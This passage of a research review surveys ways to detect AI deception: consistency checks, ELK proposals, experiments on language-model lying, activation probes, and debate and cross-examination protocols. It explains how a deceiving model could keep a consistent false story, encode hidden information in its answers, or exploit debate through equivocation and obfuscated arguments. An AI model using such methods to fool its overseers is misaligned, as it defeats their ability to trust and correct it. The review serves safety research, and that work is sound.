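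They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that performs optimally under that feedback is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training *may* still produce an evaluation simulator. The second result covers any training method that doesn't favor one model over another when both perform equally well in training. A consistency penalty calculated from the answers alone doesn't remove the problem, since an honest model and an evaluation simulator can both have a penalty of zero.

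The theorem doesn't establish how likely this outcome is. A real training method might favour honest models, for instance because they are simpler. A method that examined a model's internal workings might also be able to distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the model divide the world into the same variables, which leaves out the problem of translating between different concepts.

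### Whether the truth is easier to keep consistent

Park and colleagues compare consistency checks to the work of detectives, who look for contradictions in suspects' stories. The comparison suggests that lying takes more effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent answers that fit all the earlier ones, while an honest witness can answer from memory.

Computer science seems to support this, because deciding whether an arbitrary list of probabilities for logically related claims is coherent is NP-hard. No known method solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If every claim on the list has probability 1, the list is coherent exactly when all the claims can be true together, and deciding that is a standard hard problem. Writing out a full distribution is no easier, because it requires a probability for every combination of true and false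 claims, and there are 1,024 combinations for ten claims and more than a billion for 30.

A deceiver can stay consistent by describing one explicit false world. This takes only a list of which basic claims are true in that world, with 30 entries for 30 claims. The deceiver can then answer any "and", "or" or "not" question about the claims by looking up the entries. An honest model that is unsure about all 30 has a harder job, because it has to keep many intermediate probabilities consistent with each other. An overseer who treats inconsistency as a sign of lying could therefore suspect an honest, uncertain model and trust a dishonest one that answers everything with certainty.

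The facts still constrain a deceiver with a consistent story. The story has to fit whatever the overseer can observe, and the overseer can always ask about something new. If the deceiver claims that the compound blocks the second receptor, the overseer can ask which part of the molecule attaches to it and what should happen in animals that lack that receptor. Each answer is another claim that someone might be able to test.

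It is unclear how much these difficulties help. *ELK prize results* discusses 197 proposals for training an honest reporter, submitted to the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report. One group of proposals would reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with a task. The worry was that a dishonest reporter could encode useful information in arbitrary answers to questions people are unsure about. Some entrants therefore added consistency constraints to stop the reporter from making up each answer independently.

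The Alignment Research Center agreed that this could make the coding take much more computation, but still found a counterexample. Several possible worlds may fit everything people observe, and the reporter's choice among them can carry information. Some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, have almost no connection to the other questions. Leaving out irrelevant questions helps, but if someone might have tampered with the sensors, the observations leave many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering took place. The center awarded prizes to these proposals anyway, because the counterexample also required the pessimistic assumption that a reporter could encode information this way efficiently.

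### Experiments on inconsistency and deception

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether 16 models would deceive without being asked to. They gave each model a shuffled list of facts about who could contact whom. The facts formed a chain with one link missing, and the model had to say whether the person at one end could contact the person at the other, which they could not. Later in the same conversation, the researchers asked about two people closer together in the chain, on either side of the missing link.

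This is a monotonicity test with yes-or-no answers. The only route between the ends of the chain runs through the closer pair, so a yes to the long question entails a yes to the short one. Wu and colleagues counted a yes to the long question and a no to the short one as deceptive behaviour, because they assumed that the answer to the easier question reveals what the model believes. They also asked reversed questions ("cannot contact") to cancel out any preference for the word "yes".

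Most models rarely contradicted themselves on short chains. Contradictions became more frequent as the chains got longer, and the increase began at about five people for Phi-4, a small model, and about 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can't distinguish deception from guessing on questions that are too hard for the model, so they added a second measure. It compares accuracy on complete and broken chains to show whether a model leans towards claiming that a route exists or denying it. Models that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other (rank correlation above 0.69), which Wu and colleagues take as strong evidence of deception.

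Lack of ability could explain both scores. Suppose a model can follow short chains but loses track of long ones, and answers that a route exists whenever it loses track. It will get the long question wrong and the short one right, and it will lean consistently towards claiming a route, so it will score high on both measures without being deceptive. Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. When the researchers told two models that the user had a strong intuition that a route existed, the models leaned further towards claiming one, but their rate of contradiction hardly changed. The contradictions depended mostly on the length of the chain.

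In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) told models from 2024 to deceive and to stay consistent. About 47% to 88% of the repeated deceptions fitted the original one, depending on the model and the prompt.

To measure how many lies a check catches, researchers need examples they know are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples are hard to get. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A model playing a deceptive character may be following instructions, like an actor. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from MASK, a benchmark meant to measure lying, and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety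 researcher or an AI engineer.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt changed its belief, in which case its answers were false but honest. With the MASK characters, by contrast, telling the model to stop roleplaying almost always worked.

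A character that a model drops so easily is probably easier to catch in a contradiction than a deliberate deceiver would be, so a consistency check could do well on roleplayed lies and still miss the ones that overseers worry about. Smith and colleagues similarly say that follow-up questions are often enough to establish what a model believes, if the answers stay the same across rephrasings, but may fail when the model is sustaining a lie.

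*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by trying to detect statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intent. In one experiment, two models denied having a particular hidden goal. The researchers had trained one of them to have it, so its denial was a lie, while the other's was honest. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. A check that uses only the answers must treat identical answers the same way, so it can't tell these denials apart.

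A probe that reads the models' internal activity could detect lies that the text didn't reveal. Given one lying and one honest denial, it ranked the lie as more suspicious about 99.5% of the time. It might do worse on a goal that a model had acquired without anyone noticing, because the researchers had given these models the goal and most of the examples they used to train the probe were artificial.

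### Training a better liar

Park and colleagues think that rigorous consistency checks could make it harder for an AI to deceive people credibly. They also warn that training an AI against such checks could inadvertently make it "a more competent and consistent liar". They offer no experiment, but the receptor example shows how this could happen.

Suppose a model answers 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5 for three claims, and only the first answer is dishonest. If developers penalise monotonicity violations, the model can remove the penalty either by lowering the first answer to 0.4 or by raising the other two to 0.7. If something else in training, such as a rater who likes good news, rewards the exaggerated first answer, the model will do better by raising the others. Even projection onto the nearest consistent answers gives all three claims 0.53, which moves both honest answers away from the evidence.

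Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in a later survey, also called *AI Deception*. They describe attempts to reduce deception as a selection pressure that favours more covert forms of it.

Consistency training can still make a lie easier to catch with experiments. When the model gave "blocks receptor 2" an honest 0.4, laboratory tests of that claim would have shown nothing wrong with the model. Once training has pushed the answer up to 0.7, tests on many compounds will show that such answers are too high. But the overseer loses a warning that took almost no effort to get and must rely on laboratory work instead.

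An overseer can limit this loss by reserving some kinds of check for testing and never training on them. The overseer can also reward accuracy on checkable claims during training, as Yuan and colleagues did with forecasts. A model then loses reward for raising its estimate of "blocks receptor 2" to match a lie, provided people test such claims often enough.

### Debate and cross-examination

An overseer who knows no pharmacology may not know which follow-up question would expose a false story. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AIs debate and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information, so the second AI has a reason to find that question. With perfect play, even a judge with limited computing power could get correct answers to any question in PSPACE, a large class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory,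 however long it takes.

One weakness is that a dishonest debater can use a term in two senses. Suppose it argues that a drug is safe and effective at "the standard dose". It can then say it meant 5 milligrams when its opponent disputes the safety and 50 milligrams when its opponent disputes the effectiveness.

Researchers later added cross-examination to deal with this. A debater can question separate copies of its opponent, which can't communicate with each other, and show the judge any answers that conflict. If the debater asks how many milligrams the standard dose is, the copies must either give the same number or contradict each other. This is separate questioning again, but a capable opponent chooses the questions. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are far too long for the judge to read.

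If the dishonest debater has a single consistent story, the copies will agree and cross-examination will show no contradiction. But cross-examination will still have committed the debater to details. If the debater has settled on 50 milligrams, its opponent can attack the claim that 50 milligrams is safe. This works only if the opponent knows which detail is false and the judge can recognise that it is false.

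Sometimes neither debater can find the false detail, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater can say that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can say which.

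In prover-estimator debate, one model, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to assign probabilities to the claims, not find the false one. The prover then says whether the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion is too high, too low or about right, and picks one of the smaller claims for the next round. A human judges the claim reached in the last round.

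Before that, the prover earns most of its rewards by pointing out incoherence. The protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability its answers about the smaller claims imply, and rewards the prover if it correctly predicted the direction of the difference. This test is stricter than monotonicity because the two probabilities should match.

In the example with the large number, suppose the possible factors up to its square root fall into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. The estimator can assign a probability of 0.9 to each claim of "no factor in this range" and still assign zero to the claim that all ten are true. This is coherent because the ten uncertainties of 0.1 add up to 1. If the prover picks a range without knowing where the factor is, the estimator will usually be wrong by only 0.1, so the prover gains little. If the prover divides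 that range into ten again, the typical error falls to about 0.01.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. Against any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low without needing much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover, for its part, can win against any estimator if it can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims cause only a small error in the conclusion. More exactly, if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error.)

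For example, suppose two-thirds of a drug's studies found that it works, and the argument concludes that most did. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 300 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong, ρ is 300, and a 0.1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 30% chance that the conclusion is wrong. The protocol may therefore reject a long, correct argument in which every step is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one.

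The first guarantee requires the estimator to have a joint distribution over the smaller claims in each round, and the bound on its computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q claims. This factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten, so each round can include only a few claims.

Both guarantees also assume that the human judgments in the last round are right. In a debate about the diamond, the judge can confirm a last claim such as "the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal" by looking. But if the last claim is that nobody has tampered with the camera, and the tampering is good enough to fool the judge, the debate will reward the same false answer that a human simulator would give.
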